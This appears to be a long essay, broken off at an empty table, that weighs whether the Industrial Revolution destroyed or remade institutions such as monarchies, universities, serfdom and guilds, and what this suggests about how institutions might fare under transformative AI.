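# Did the Industrial Revolution break institutions, religions and political systems? The historical record and what it implies for transformative AI

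## The question, the period and how survival is measured

The Industrial Revolution was the shift to mechanised, fossil-fuelled production that began in Britain around 1760 and later spread to most of the world. People who expect artificial intelligence to cause a similarly large change often cite it as a precedent. The Industrial Revolution's effect on institutions is hard to judge. The Catholic Church, the British Parliament and Islam are all older than the steam engine and still exist. The Holy Roman Empire had lasted more than 800 years when its last emperor dissolved it in 1806. Legal serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land across much of central and eastern Europe, is also gone, as are most of the monarchies in which the king or queen governed.

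"Institution" can mean a lasting organisation or a lasting set of rules, and these examples include both. The Church and Parliament are organisations, with officers and property. Serfdom was a set of rules with nobody in charge. Islam is harder to classify because it has many organisations but no central one, so its survival depends on whether people keep believing and practising. The end of an organisation is easier to date, because it can close on a particular day, while rules can lapse in one province and hold for decades in the next.

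### When the Industrial Revolution happened, and where

Cotton was the first industry to mechanise. In 1764 James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin several threads at once. British manufacturers adopted mechanised spinning quickly in the 1780s, and steam power and iron output grew fast after 1800. Britain imported 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1750; its textile industry used 52 million pounds in 1800 and 588 million in 1850. By about 1840 mechanised production had spread to continental Europe and the United States. After a slack period that began in the late 1830s, a second wave from about 1870 brought cheap steel, mass production and electricity grids. Japan industrialised in the late nineteenth century, and much of Asia and Africa in the twentieth at the earliest.

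Scholars date the Industrial Revolution differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, place it in Britain between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, but they also use the term for the whole transition to self-sustaining growth that followed. Crawford (2022) goes wider still, treating steam and coal as highlights of broader and longer trends. The wider the dates, the more institutions will be counted as ending during the Industrial Revolution, whatever the cause.

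The Industrial Revolution began at different times in different societies. In 1800, when it was already forty years old in Lancashire, less than 0.1% of the world's cotton cloth was made on machinery invented in Britain, so for most of humanity it had not yet begun. The Holy Roman Empire, which ended in 1806, looks like an early casualty if the period is dated from Britain's industrialisation, but factories were still scarce in the German lands, so the empire ended before industry arrived there. A fair test therefore dates the start of the period separately for each society. An "abrupt break" is the end or remaking of an institution within about one generation (25 to 30 years) of the technology's arrival in that society.

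Even deciding when industrialisation arrived in a place takes some judgement. China and India did most of the world's manufacturing before industrialisation, and cheap factory cloth could reach an Indian weaver's customers long before anyone built a mill nearby.

### Transformative AI as a unit of size

The other half of the comparison is "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions. The rough one requires only that AI set off a transition on the scale of either revolution, or a larger one. The detailed one sets out three ways to qualify:

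- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- An AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver of such a transition.

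Karnofsky added that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Neither includes institutions. Karnofsky did write that the two earlier revolutions brought fundamental and permanent changes in the nature of civilisation, but that is too general to show what happened to a particular church or parliament.

Three years later, Open Philanthropy found that most readers still took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) tried to correct this by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history: life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to make war, and political freedom. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than anything after the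 Black Death or the two world wars. Political freedom is the measure closest to institutions, but it is defined as the share of people who live in a democracy, so it doesn't distinguish a monarchy that gave up its power and kept its crown from one that was overthrown in a revolution.

Muehlhauser also suggested, in a footnote, that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. If so, an observer looking in 1810 for the effects of machines on Europe's institutions would have found little, but would have been wrong to feel reassured.

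Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions of transformative AI, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and complained in particular that nobody had spelled out what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve. Their own test is whether a change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity passes, because removing it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. But a parliament can install electric light and carry on as before, so a change can be irreversible without causing institutions to collapse. There is also doubt about how exceptional the Industrial Revolution was as economic growth. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, says at the start of *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) that it has no considered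 view.

A forecaster can therefore accept that AI will be transformative in the full sense and still have no opinion on whether the papacy or the United States Constitution will survive to 2100.

### Three senses of persistence

Persistence means survival through a transition. An institution can persist in its name and legal identity, in its rules, or in its power or function, and the British monarchy has persisted to very different degrees in these three respects.

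On name and legal identity there is almost nothing to tell. Charles III sits on the throne that William and Mary accepted in 1689.

According to the Institute for Government's *Future challenges for the monarchy* (2023), Parliament has altered the rules of succession four times, most recently in 2013. It has also amended the religious tests for a new monarch, revised the arrangements for a substitute when the monarch is incapable, and in 2011 changed how the monarchy is funded.

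The British monarchy has lost most of its power. Hazell and Morris (2017), in *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left*, review what remained. A monarch last refused assent to a bill in 1707 and last dismissed a prime minister in 1834, when William IV replaced Lord Melbourne with Robert Peel, a move that damaged the king. In 1931 George V was still able to persuade Ramsay MacDonald to lead a coalition instead of resigning. When the Conservatives began to elect their leader in 1965, the monarch lost the little discretion that had remained when a prime minister left mid-term. Hazell and Morris conclude that Britain is in effect "a democratic republic whilst retaining monarchical forms". In exchange, the monarch received softer entitlements, which the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot described as the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn (quoted in The Independent's guide to the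 constitution).

Hazell and Morris listed the royal power to dissolve Parliament among the lost powers because Parliament had abolished it in 2011. Parliament restored it in 2022. The prime minister still picks the date of dissolution, so the restoration changed the rules but returned little power to the monarch.

The Institute for Government and UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent* both date the last refusal of assent to 1708. Sources that say 1707 differ only in the calendar they use, because Queen Anne refused the Scottish Militia Bill in March and the English legal year then began on the 25th of that month. Her refusal came half a century before the first cotton mills of the Industrial Revolution. The textbook chapter *The British Parliament in the Eighteenth Century* describes royal assent as virtually automatic from the early part of that century. Melbourne's dismissal came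 in the middle of industrialisation, and the Conservative leadership rules came long after it. Hazell and Morris trace the whole decline to the Civil War of the 1640s and say the monarch's powers have shrunk in every century since. Anyone who compared the monarchy of 1680 with that of 1900 and attributed the difference to factories would overlook a decline that was well under way before industrialisation.

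An institution can also lose its name and yet survive in almost every other sense, for example if a revolutionary government renames the royal tax office but keeps its clerks, ledgers and methods.

### Counting forwards and backwards

Single cases can't show how institutions in general fared, so we need to count how many survived. The two ways of counting give different results from the same facts.

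Suppose a country had 100 institutions before it industrialised, and 40 of them still exist. People have since founded 160 more, all of which still exist, so the country has 200 today. The forward count is the share of the old institutions that survived, which is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The backward count is the share of today's institutions that are old, which is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

The backward count depends on how many new institutions are founded, even when the number of survivors stays the same. If 10 new institutions are founded instead of 160, the backward count is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If 360 are founded, it is 40 out of 400, or 10%. In each case 60 old institutions died, so the forward count stays at 40%. A low backward count may only mean that a growing society founded many new institutions. The forward count is needed to measure how dangerous a transition was for the institutions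 that existed when it began.

The forward count is harder to get because it requires a list of the institutions that vanished. Survivorship bias is the error of judging durability from the institutions that lasted without counting those that didn't. A visitor to the invented country today could tour the 40 surviving institutions, find them all sturdy, and conclude that old institutions are nearly indestructible, because the other 60 have no buildings to visit.

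A real example comes from Clark Kerr, who ran the University of California and observed that 60 of the 75 Western institutions founded before 1520 that survive intact are universities. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal* repeats the figure as proof that universities are resilient (the totals vary from one telling to another). But 60 out of 75 is the share of universities among survivors, which is neither a forward count nor a backward one. It would be the same whether Europe had founded 65 universities before 1520 or 600.

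The University of Oxford's *University foundations in Europe, 1400-1800* gives the number of universities founded as well as the number still active, which Kerr's list does not. Europeans had founded around 50 universities by 1400, and 32 were still active, so a forward count gives a survival rate of about 64%. Another 13 universities were founded by 1450 and 21 more by 1500. Even if every university had stayed open through that century, the original 32 would have made up less than half of the total by 1500 because of these new foundations.

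About 18 of those early universities had failed by 1400, long before industrialisation. Institutions end in every period, so a forward count means little without an estimate of how many would have ended anyway. Historians of survival express this as a hazard rate, the chance that an institution still in existence ends in the next unit of time. Even a steady hazard of about 0.37% a year would produce a 40% forward count over 250 years. If the old institutions were already ending at that rate before industrialisation, it need not have caused any of them to end.

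A count also depends on how the counter defines persistence. Of the 40 survivors in the invented country, perhaps 15 still hold the power they once had, so the forward count is 15% if persistence means keeping that power. A count also gives the Catholic Church and a village guild equal weight.

### What the disagreement is about

There are three broad readings of the record. The survival reading is that many of the world's major institutions survived industrialisation and still exist, so a change of that size need not destroy today's countries, religions and constitutions. The break reading is that industrialisation ended or remade the arrangements that had ordered most people's lives for centuries, and that some of the famous institutions that survived kept little besides their names. The gradual reading is that the change was very deep but took several generations, which gave institutions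 time to adapt or fade.

People disagree about whether institutions survived the Industrial Revolution partly because they define survival differently. Two people can agree on every fact about the British monarchy and still disagree about whether it survived, because one judges by whether Britain still has a monarch and the other by whether the monarch still vetoes laws. The speed of change is a more factual matter, though it depends on the start date and on whether one measures the spread of the machines or of their consequences.

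It is harder to establish why an institution ended. The last Holy Roman Emperor gave up his title under pressure from Napoleon, whose armies owed little to the steam engine. Wars and revolutions ended many other old institutions, and those losses can be attributed to industrialisation only to the extent that it caused the wars and revolutions.

Someone could settle all of that and still dispute whether AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The mills needed huge numbers of workers, who could strike and eventually vote. AI that met Karnofsky's condition about jobs could do most of that work without them. It might also spread in years, whereas the steam engine took decades, so an institution that once had three generations to adapt might have only part of one.

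## The case that existing institutions survived industrialisation

In 1750 the Romanovs reigned in Russia, the Habsburgs in Vienna, the Hohenzollerns in Berlin and the Ottoman sultans in Constantinople. A pope headed the Catholic Church, and Britain had a king, two houses of Parliament and an established Church. All of these institutions were still in place in 1900, when Britain had been industrial for over a century and Germany for about sixty years. They had changed a good deal, but nobody had replaced them. On the survival reading, a transition as large as industrialisation does not by itself destroy institutions.

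These survivors show that an institution could survive industrialisation, but not how likely it was to do so. The end date also matters, because by 1925 all four dynasties had fallen, as had the Qing in China.

### Clark and Mayer on the old order

Two historians went further and argued that the old elites kept much of their power as well as their titles.

The British historian J. C. D. Clark made this case for England in *English Society, 1688–1832* (1985). He described England in those years as an *ancien régime*, the French term for the order that the Revolution of 1789 overthrew. The aristocracy and gentry governed, the Church of England had a privileged legal position, and most people accepted both Church and crown as symbols of national unity. His evidence is mostly about religion and allegiance. He argued that the main challenge to this order came from religious dissent. The only realistic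 alternative to the Hanoverian kings was Jacobitism, the movement to restore the exiled Stuarts, and it also offered a king with a religious claim to the throne. Clark thought the Anglican monarchy grew stronger when Jacobitism collapsed during the Seven Years' War (1756–63). If so, England's old order was consolidating just as the first cotton machines appeared.

Clark also complained that historians searched the eighteenth century for signs of the industrial society they knew was coming. His colleagues accepted parts of his account, though they may have thought them exaggerated, and several credited him with drawing attention to religion, which they agreed their field had neglected. But evidence about allegiance shows only what people regarded as legitimate. The monarch had stopped vetoing bills by the early eighteenth century, so the English could revere the crown, as Clark described,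 while ministers did more and more of the governing.

Citing Clark in support of survival is awkward because he holds that the old order ended between 1828 and 1832, when Parliament opened most public offices to Protestant Dissenters and Catholics and reformed the franchise. That end came about seventy years after mechanisation began, too slowly to count as an abrupt break.

Arno Mayer, a historian at Princeton, extended the argument to all of Europe and up to 1914. *History Memory and Arno Mayer* (Malik, 2024) explains that liberal and Marxist historians had agreed that the bourgeoisie, the class that owned commercial and industrial capital, replaced the aristocracy as Europe's rulers in the nineteenth century. Mayer argued in *The Persistence of the Old Regime* (1981) that landed elites stayed dominant until well into the twentieth century.

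The historian A. J. P. Taylor summarised Mayer's evidence in a review of the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1981. Textiles were the main product of early industry, but they did not bring their makers huge fortunes or political power. Land brought both, and aristocrats owned most of it. Nicholas II listed himself as "landowner" in the Russian census of 1897. Aristocrats also held much of the political power in Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia. Mayer also used architecture as evidence, interpreting the Gothic and classical town halls, parliaments and museums of the period as an aristocratic attempt to evoke the times when nobles really had been supreme.

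Taylor accepted most of the economic facts but thought them incomplete. Much of the landowners' money came from city rents, coal royalties and land sales to railways, so it depended on industry that other people had built. France fitted the thesis badly because it was plainly a bourgeois republic from the 1870s. In England, Taylor saw a compromise in which manufacturers sent their sons to Eton and titled politicians learned to speak at mass meetings. A manufacturer who commissioned a castle was showing that he was as grand as any duke. Taylor quoted Engels's remark that "society became more and more bourgeois while the political order remained feudal".

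Taylor's objections weaken Mayer's claim about who held power, but they fit rather well with the view that existing institutions survived. Lloyd George, a radical politician, ended up an earl, and trade union leaders took seats in the House of Lords. The chamber kept its name and many of its customs by admitting people who might otherwise have wanted to abolish it.

Mayer was not optimistic about adaptation. *Arno J. Mayer as Historian*, an essay on his work, finds in it a recurring conflict between parties of movement and parties of order, with the old governing elites on the side of order. *The Persistence of the Old Regime* argues that these elites, fearing for their position, drove Europe to war in 1914, and that it took two world wars and the Holocaust to dislodge them. Pfannkuche's summary of the book describes a regime that in 1914 was still dominant but starting to weaken, with German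 aristocrats terrified by the rise of the Social Democrats. Taylor doubted that any of this explained the war. If Mayer was right, though, the old elites' strength in 1900 helped cause their fall and was not a sign that they were safe. Russia fits the survival reading especially badly, because heavy industry grew fast there only from the 1890s and the monarchy fell within a generation, in 1917.

### Kerr's list and the universities that closed

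The best-known version of Clark Kerr's list of surviving institutions, from *The Uses of the University*, has about 85 institutions; another has 75. Neither version includes institutions that failed, but figures on failures exist for universities.

European universities rarely disappeared between 1400 and 1625. On a strict definition, Europe had 29 working universities in 1400, slightly fewer than Oxford's figure of 32. Founders added another 46 by 1625, and only two disappeared, so a university's average chance of disappearing was less than 0.02% a year.

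In 1793 the French revolutionary Convention abolished every university and academy in France. *Academic Human Capital in European Countries and Regions, 1200-1793* (Curtis, de la Croix and colleagues, 2025) describes how French armies then took the policy to neighbouring regions. According to the University of Oxford, over 50 European universities were suppressed between 1793 and 1811. Europe had 143 active universities in 1790, so roughly a third closed in eighteen years. The hazard rate was about 2.4% a year, more than a hundred times the earlier one. Historians define universities differently, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible definition would close a gap that large.

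Kerr knew about these closures. In a December 1980 lecture, published as *The Failure of Academic Reform in the United States and Western Europe* (Kerr, 1981), he began his account of nineteenth-century university reform with Napoleon's destruction of the old French system.

Germany shows how misleading a list of survivors can be. It had 35 universities in 1789, and 18 of them disappeared during the revolutionary period. New ones opened in Berlin in 1810, Breslau in 1811 and Bonn in 1818, bringing the total to 20. Only 49% of the universities that existed in 1789 survived, even though 85% of those open in 1818 were older than the Revolution.

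Curtis and colleagues end their data in 1793 so that this exceptional political upheaval won't distort the long-run trends. Soldiers and legislators closed these universities while factories were still scarce in France and Germany, so a defender of the survival reading can fairly say that industrialisation was not the cause. But the closures were partly a rationalisation of provision across Napoleonic Europe, which probably removed many small and weak universities. The universities that later lived through industrialisation had already survived these closures, so they may have been sturdier than a typical university of 1750.

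American colleges are a more direct test of whether institutions survived industrialisation, because they are the kind of institution that dominates Kerr's list and they were operating while the country industrialised. The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that only one in five of the colleges created before the Civil War of 1861–65 survived, which he called "an incredible rate of failure". He blamed competition between religious denominations and between towns, which had spread money and talent across far too many tiny colleges. Leaving out colleges that barely opened would change the proportion.

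### Why an institution might last

Some institutions may have survived by changing what they do while keeping their names. *How Have Universities Survived for Nearly a Millenium* (Cutler and Glaeser, 2026) applies this explanation to universities, which began as guilds of teachers. Universities still give their academics unusual freedom, which attracts people who want to pursue new knowledge. Those people, together with philanthropists, have changed universities' work in ways that firms rarely manage. A candle company, for example, may employ nobody who is free to start working on light bulbs.

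Kerr distinguished university reforms designed for academic reasons from those made in response to student demand. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many American universities dropped nearly all required courses outside a student's main subject because students objected to them. When jobs became scarcer, students asked for vocational courses. Universities that meet such demands keep their students, though they may disappoint reformers.

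The need an institution serves may also outlast the economy in which it began. In *State-Building and the Origin of Universities in Europe, 800-1800*, Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2022) argue that universities arose from competition between secular rulers and the Catholic Church, which had almost monopolised the training of lawyers, theologians and philosophers. Governments still needed lawyers after steam power arrived, but they had much less use for a guild's monopoly on making cloth.

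Legal rights and property can also protect an institution. Medieval Europeans developed the corporation, a lasting body of unrelated people with a common purpose, and a university organised this way could outlive its founders. Land or an endowment could also help it survive some bad decades. But guilds and monasteries were corporations too, and Henry VIII's government closed the English monasteries in the 1530s and seized their land. In that case, wealth made an institution a more attractive target. Geoff Mulgan concludes in *As history shows, universities must adapt to a changing world* that no institution has "a divine right to exist". Legal rights protect an institution only while the state respects them, and the French Convention showed that this could change quickly.

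The last explanation is coordination. People use an existing institution partly because everyone else does. Even if most members of a parliament and most voters would prefer a different assembly, anyone who set up a rival alone would have no taxes, no obedient officials and no laws that courts would enforce, so it makes sense for each of them to keep using the old parliament and try to change it from inside. Familiarity also makes an institution easy to copy. Higher Education Strategy Associates observe that a campus is instantly recognisable in Nairobi, Tianjin or Regina, so founders of a new university can borrow a form that students and employers already understand.

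But coordination can also make a collapse sudden. If officials start to expect other officials to stop obeying the king, each has a reason to stop first, and a monarchy that looked secure can fall within months. An institution that lasts because of coordination may therefore show few signs of decline before it collapses.

These explanations also help explain what happened to the American colleges. The colleges had little property, and a family that lost its local college could often find another nearby. Parliament and the Catholic Church were far wealthier and much harder to do without.

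### The inference to AI

If we apply the survival argument to AI, we should expect today's states and faiths to still exist after the transition, unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise. The argument does not establish how much power they will keep.

In an essay on AI and historical change, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that limited regulation, strong research universities, reliance on markets and the rule of law may be enough to deal with AI if it resembles the First Industrial Revolution, the age of exploration or the digital revolution. In that case, the world of 2225 might be unrecognisable to us, but existing systems could manage the change within any one lifetime. The essay's example is an English labourer born in 1760, who might have heard of steam engines by his death in 1820 but still dug ditches as he always had.

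The R Street Institute does not claim that AI will turn out this way. It focuses mostly on another possibility, a "structural transformation" that changes the basis of daily life within a lifetime and could sweep existing systems away "with great speed". Its two main precedents are the aftermath of the Black Death and the Second Industrial Revolution of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It illustrates the second with an invented American who was born in 1865 to a family that ploughed with mules, worked in factories and offices, and died in 1945.

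The same essay therefore treats one phase of industrialisation as reassuring and the next as a warning, so a forecaster has to decide which phase AI resembles. The second phase did less damage to American institutions than the phrase "sweep them away" suggests. Congress, the presidency and the Supreme Court all lasted from 1865 to 1945 under the same much-amended Constitution, though their work changed as the American state took on pensions, labour disputes and the regulation of industry. So even the essay's example of upheaval gives some support to the default expectation, at least for one rich country that won its wars.

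The support is weaker for institutions in general. The best counts cover universities and colleges, and in those that follow institutions forward in time, survival ranges from almost complete to one in five. A large state or a world religion may well be safer than a frontier college because it has more members and resources, but neither Kerr's list nor the university figures can test that.

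## The case that industrialisation broke with the past

Those who think industrialisation broke with the past object to judging the record by counting institutions, because a count gives the House of Lords, with its few hundred members, the same weight as serfdom, which bound tens of millions of peasants. They argue that although churches and crowns kept their names, industrialisation changed what governments did, how people worked and which group they felt they belonged to. These changes came within a few generations, after agrarian states had kept much the same shape for several thousand years.

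In *Nations and Nationalism* (1983), the philosopher and social anthropologist Ernest Gellner described agrarian societies as having a small ruling class of warriors, priests and officials above many farming communities that had little to do with one another. Rulers wanted little from their subjects beyond taxes and peace, and often preferred to be culturally distinct from them. In early nineteenth-century Tunisia, for example, the ruling class considered itself Turkish, though it couldn't speak Turkish. Governments in industrial countries, by contrast, put every child through years of school, usually in an official language.

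Industrialisation also changed how people worked. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, describes how British industrialists split crafts into small tasks that unskilled workers could do in large factories. In American manufacturing, the share of skilled workers fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Boix also argues that industrialisation and economic liberalism together destroyed most of Europe's feudal rights, guilds, internal trade barriers and separate local jurisdictions, which disappeared in name as well as in power.

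### How large the change was

The best-known attempt to measure the break is Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* He charted six measures, including life expectancy and the share of people living in a democracy, from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, and found that all six turned sharply upwards shortly after 1800. World income per head stayed between about $90 and $200 (in 1990 prices) until 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have shifted by about 5 years over the whole pre-industrial period, then rose by about 36 years. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, he summarised recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened."

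Muehlhauser's result depends a good deal on the data he could find. He had no continuous early series for life expectancy and poverty, so he drew slowly rising lines to represent what historians believe. His figures for energy and war-making come from the historian Ian Morris and cover only the most developed regions of East and West. The democracy data start in 1800, and the chart shows zero for every earlier year, although he is confident that better data would look much the same. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or on trust and community. He also assumed that industrialisation caused the upturn, an assumption he called "quite plausibly wrong".

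Political freedom is the least reliable of the six measures. Muehlhauser would have preferred to chart the share of people not enslaved, but lacked the data. He guessed that this share might not have followed the other measures closely until about 1900, and that the share of people with the vote would have risen later and more gradually than the share living in a democracy. Boix's dates also place the political upturn long after the first factories. Before 1848, only a few American states and Swiss cantons combined votes for all men with fairly competitive elections, and in 1914 only about a fifth of independent states did.

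The early factory decades were also bad for many of the people who lived through them, which a global chart covering three thousand years does not show. Life expectancy in Britain's industrial towns did not return to its eighteenth-century level until the 1870s, and British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760.

How sudden the upturn looks depends partly on the scale of the chart. On an ordinary scale, anything that grows by a steady percentage looks flat and then nearly vertical. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, accepted the size of the improvement but questioned the sharpness of the turn. Muehlhauser reports that the jump is still visible on a logarithmic scale, which shows steady percentage growth as a straight line. AI Impacts instead plotted the size of the world economy against the time it took to double. On that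 graph the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend, though the group calls its analysis "very crude". Growth may therefore have been speeding up long before industrialisation.

Even perfect charts would not settle the main claim, because a country could become thirty times richer under the same constitution. The case for a break also needs an explanation of how machines change laws and governments, which three well-known books offer.

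### New classes

The oldest account, Marx and Engels's *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), starts its argument from how people produce things. Guilds had controlled medieval industry, but they could not supply the larger markets that opened after Europeans reached America and sailed round Africa. Manufacturers with bigger workshops replaced the guild masters, and steam then turned the most successful manufacturers into industrial millionaires. At each step this class, the bourgeoisie, gained political power as well as money. When feudal property law held production back, the bourgeoisie overthrew it and set up free competition and a constitution suited to it. Provinces with their own laws and taxes merged into nations with "one code of laws" and one customs tariff.

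Marx and Engels expected the process to repeat. Factories gathered workers in large numbers and reduced them to similar conditions. Railways let them organise across a country in years, which had taken medieval townsmen centuries. The workers would then overthrow the bourgeoisie.

If this is right, political change should follow economic change, and it should go furthest where industry is most advanced. Germany fits the claim about centralisation, though imperfectly. It had 39 states in 1815, and most had joined a single empire by 1871, about thirty years after mechanised production reached the country. A common civil code took effect in 1900. But a customs union had begun in 1834, slightly before the factories, and Prussia's king and army did most of the unifying.

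Russia does not fit this argument, because its workers' revolution succeeded in 1917, when most Russians were still peasants. If industrialisation caused such revolutions, the first should have come where factories had gathered the most workers, which at the time meant countries such as Britain, Germany and the United States.

Another problem with using Marx and Engels as evidence about the Industrial Revolution is that their story begins with overseas trade, some 250 years before the spinning jenny. They describe the old order as already "tottering" when steam arrived.

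### Labour and land for sale

Polanyi (1944) argued in *The Great Transformation* that the break came from the creation of markets in land and labour rather than from machinery. People had traded goods for thousands of years, but custom, law and religion had limited the sale of land and the terms on which people worked. Nineteenth-century governments removed many of these limits. Polanyi called labour and land "fictitious commodities" because nobody produces them for sale. Labour is human activity, and land is part of nature. When supply and demand alone set wages, a fall in wages means hunger for the families who depend on them.

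People therefore try to protect themselves. Polanyi called the whole process the "double movement". The market kept expanding for about a century, while a countermovement of factory laws, tariffs, trade unions and social insurance checked it in particular directions. He thought this protection was vital but incompatible with a self-regulating market. The strain built up until the international economy collapsed in the 1930s, along with liberal government in several countries.

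On this account, the first reactions should come soon after a government exposes people to the market, and the worst crises should occur where markets have gone furthest. England fits the claim about timing. From 1795, many parishes topped up low wages according to the price of bread. Parliament moved to end these payments in 1834 with a law that tried to make the able-bodied poor choose between working at the market wage and entering the workhouse. Thirteen years later, Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day.

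Italy fits this argument badly. Mussolini took power in 1922, seven years before the Wall Street crash, when more Italians worked in farming than in industry. Britain had gone much further towards a market society but kept its parliamentary government throughout the 1930s.

Polanyi's account is also very flexible. A ten-hour law, a tariff and a fascist government can all count as countermovements, so it is hard to name a political response that would contradict the account. Marx and Engels instead explained the ten-hour law as something workers won by exploiting divisions among the bourgeoisie, and the law's existence doesn't show which explanation is better. Vancura (2011) objects that part of Polanyi's case rests on his preference for socialism rather than on analysis.

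The dictatorships of the 1930s also came a century after the English law of 1834. Even if the law caused them, a change that took a century was not an abrupt break.

### Schools, languages and nations

Gellner's explanation starts from the kind of worker that a growing economy needs. In the chapter *Industrial Society*, Gellner argues step by step:

- Continual growth requires continual changes in jobs, so people can't simply inherit their parents' occupations.
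- They must be able to retrain, and to communicate in writing with strangers who don't share their local background.
- A family or village can't teach these skills to the necessary standard. That takes primary schools, secondary schools to train their teachers, and universities above them.
- Only a state can pay for and supervise such a system, and the system has to use a standard language.

People's job prospects and self-respect then depend on the language and culture of their schooling, so they want a state that uses that language. Gellner concluded that control of legitimate education had become more important to the state than control of legitimate violence. This is how he explained nationalism, the principle that political and national boundaries should match.

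Nationalism should therefore arrive with industrialisation and cause the most trouble where the borders of states and languages don't coincide. It should cause less trouble on Europe's Atlantic coast, where several kingdoms already matched a language fairly well, than in the empires further east. Gellner expected the transition to be violent, since rulers seldom give up territory willingly and people find it painful to change their culture.

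Japan fits Gellner's account of schooling well. Its government founded a national school system in 1872, the year a model mechanised silk mill opened at Tomioka. By the early 1900s, about a generation later, over nine in ten children were in primary school, according to official figures, and teachers were promoting a standard language based on educated Tokyo speech. But officials set up the schools before industry needed many literate workers, partly because they had seen what industrial countries had. Gellner stressed that later industrialisers differed from the first because they knew industrialisation was possible.

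England is a serious problem for Gellner's theory. It made elementary schooling compulsory in 1880, about 120 years after mechanisation began, while Prussia had decreed compulsory schooling in 1763, long before it had factories. Boix's account of factory work suggests why. The early mills mostly needed unskilled workers, and only the electrified factories of the twentieth century needed workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Gellner may be right about what mature industry requires but wrong about how the first factories affected institutions.

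He also admitted that Scottish nationalism, which rests on shared history and not on a separate language, might contradict his model. He estimated that the world had about 8,000 languages but only around 200 states, so most groups that could have demanded a state never did. His model is much better at explaining why industrial societies tend towards nation-states than at explaining which nations get them.

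### What would count against a break

A critic can object that "everything changed" cannot be tested, because some things change in any century and a believer in the break can say that whatever survived did so only in name. Gellner thought that nobody could untangle the causes of the first industrialisation, since that would require rerunning history many times. But one can still test the narrower claim that industrialisation abruptly changed the rules governing most people's work, schooling and legal status. One can list the rules that applied before industry arrived and check which of them courts and officials still enforced two generations (fifty or sixty years) later. An abrupt break should take only about one generation, but the second allows for doubt about when industry arrived. If most of the old rules still applied by then, there was no abrupt break in those areas, even if the country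 had many factories.

A break with the past can also come before industrialisation. France's revolutionaries abolished the guilds in 1791, when the country had few factories, so industry can hardly have caused that change.

The evidence from Britain is mixed. The laws that kept Dissenters and Catholics out of most public offices were still in force in the mid-1820s, and Parliament repealed most of them in 1828 and 1829. They count against a break if industrialisation began in 1760, more than sixty years earlier, but not if it began in the 1780s, when mechanised spinning spread quickly. The master and servant laws, which had roots in the fourteenth century, count against a break on either date. Until 1875, an English worker who quit before the end of a contract could be imprisoned under them. Factory and mine owners used these laws regularly because, like earlier employers, they wanted to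 stop workers from leaving.

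## The case that change was deep but took generations

In 1771 Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire. A century later, the master and servant laws were still in force. On the gradual reading, such delays are normal. Economic growth accelerated slowly and Parliament changed the law even later, so the total change was enormous over 150 years but modest in most decades.

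The economic part of this argument comes from gradualism, the view among economic historians that British growth accelerated slowly during the Industrial Revolution.

### How fast the economy grew

In the 1960s the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that growth in Britain's national output accelerated sharply during the Industrial Revolution. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, gives their estimate as a jump from less than 1% a year to 3.4% in the 1780s. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later arrived at much lower figures. Their 1992 paper, *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, put growth at 0.6% a year before 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1800 and 1.9% from 1800 to 1830.

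The population was growing too, so output per head rose more slowly. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* gives Crafts's estimates as 0.31% a year for 1700–60 and 0.35% for 1780–1801. At 0.35% a year, output per head takes about 200 years to double and rises by 11% in thirty years. Few people would notice that, especially when one bad harvest could raise the price of bread by much more.

These revisions hardly changed estimates of the economy's size in about 1850, so slower growth before then means that Britain was already richer in 1750 than Deane and Cole had thought. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, reports that historians now generally accept this. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, also concludes that growth accelerated gradually, without a "take-off". Both men were judging their own work, but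 later national accounts by other historians broadly agree with them.

### The weight of cotton

Much of the difference between the old and new estimates comes from the weight given to cotton. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. In 1982 Harley criticised an older index of industrial output by Walther Hoffmann, who had assumed that industries without figures grew as fast as the average of those with figures. That assumption in effect doubled cotton's weight from 6% to 12%. Harley also thought Deane and Cole had put too much weight on overseas trade, which grew partly because of wars and the rising population of the colonies.

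Suppose a country's industry consists of cotton and everything else. Over fifty years cotton output grows twentyfold and everything else doubles.

| Value given to cotton | Output at the start | Output after 50 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
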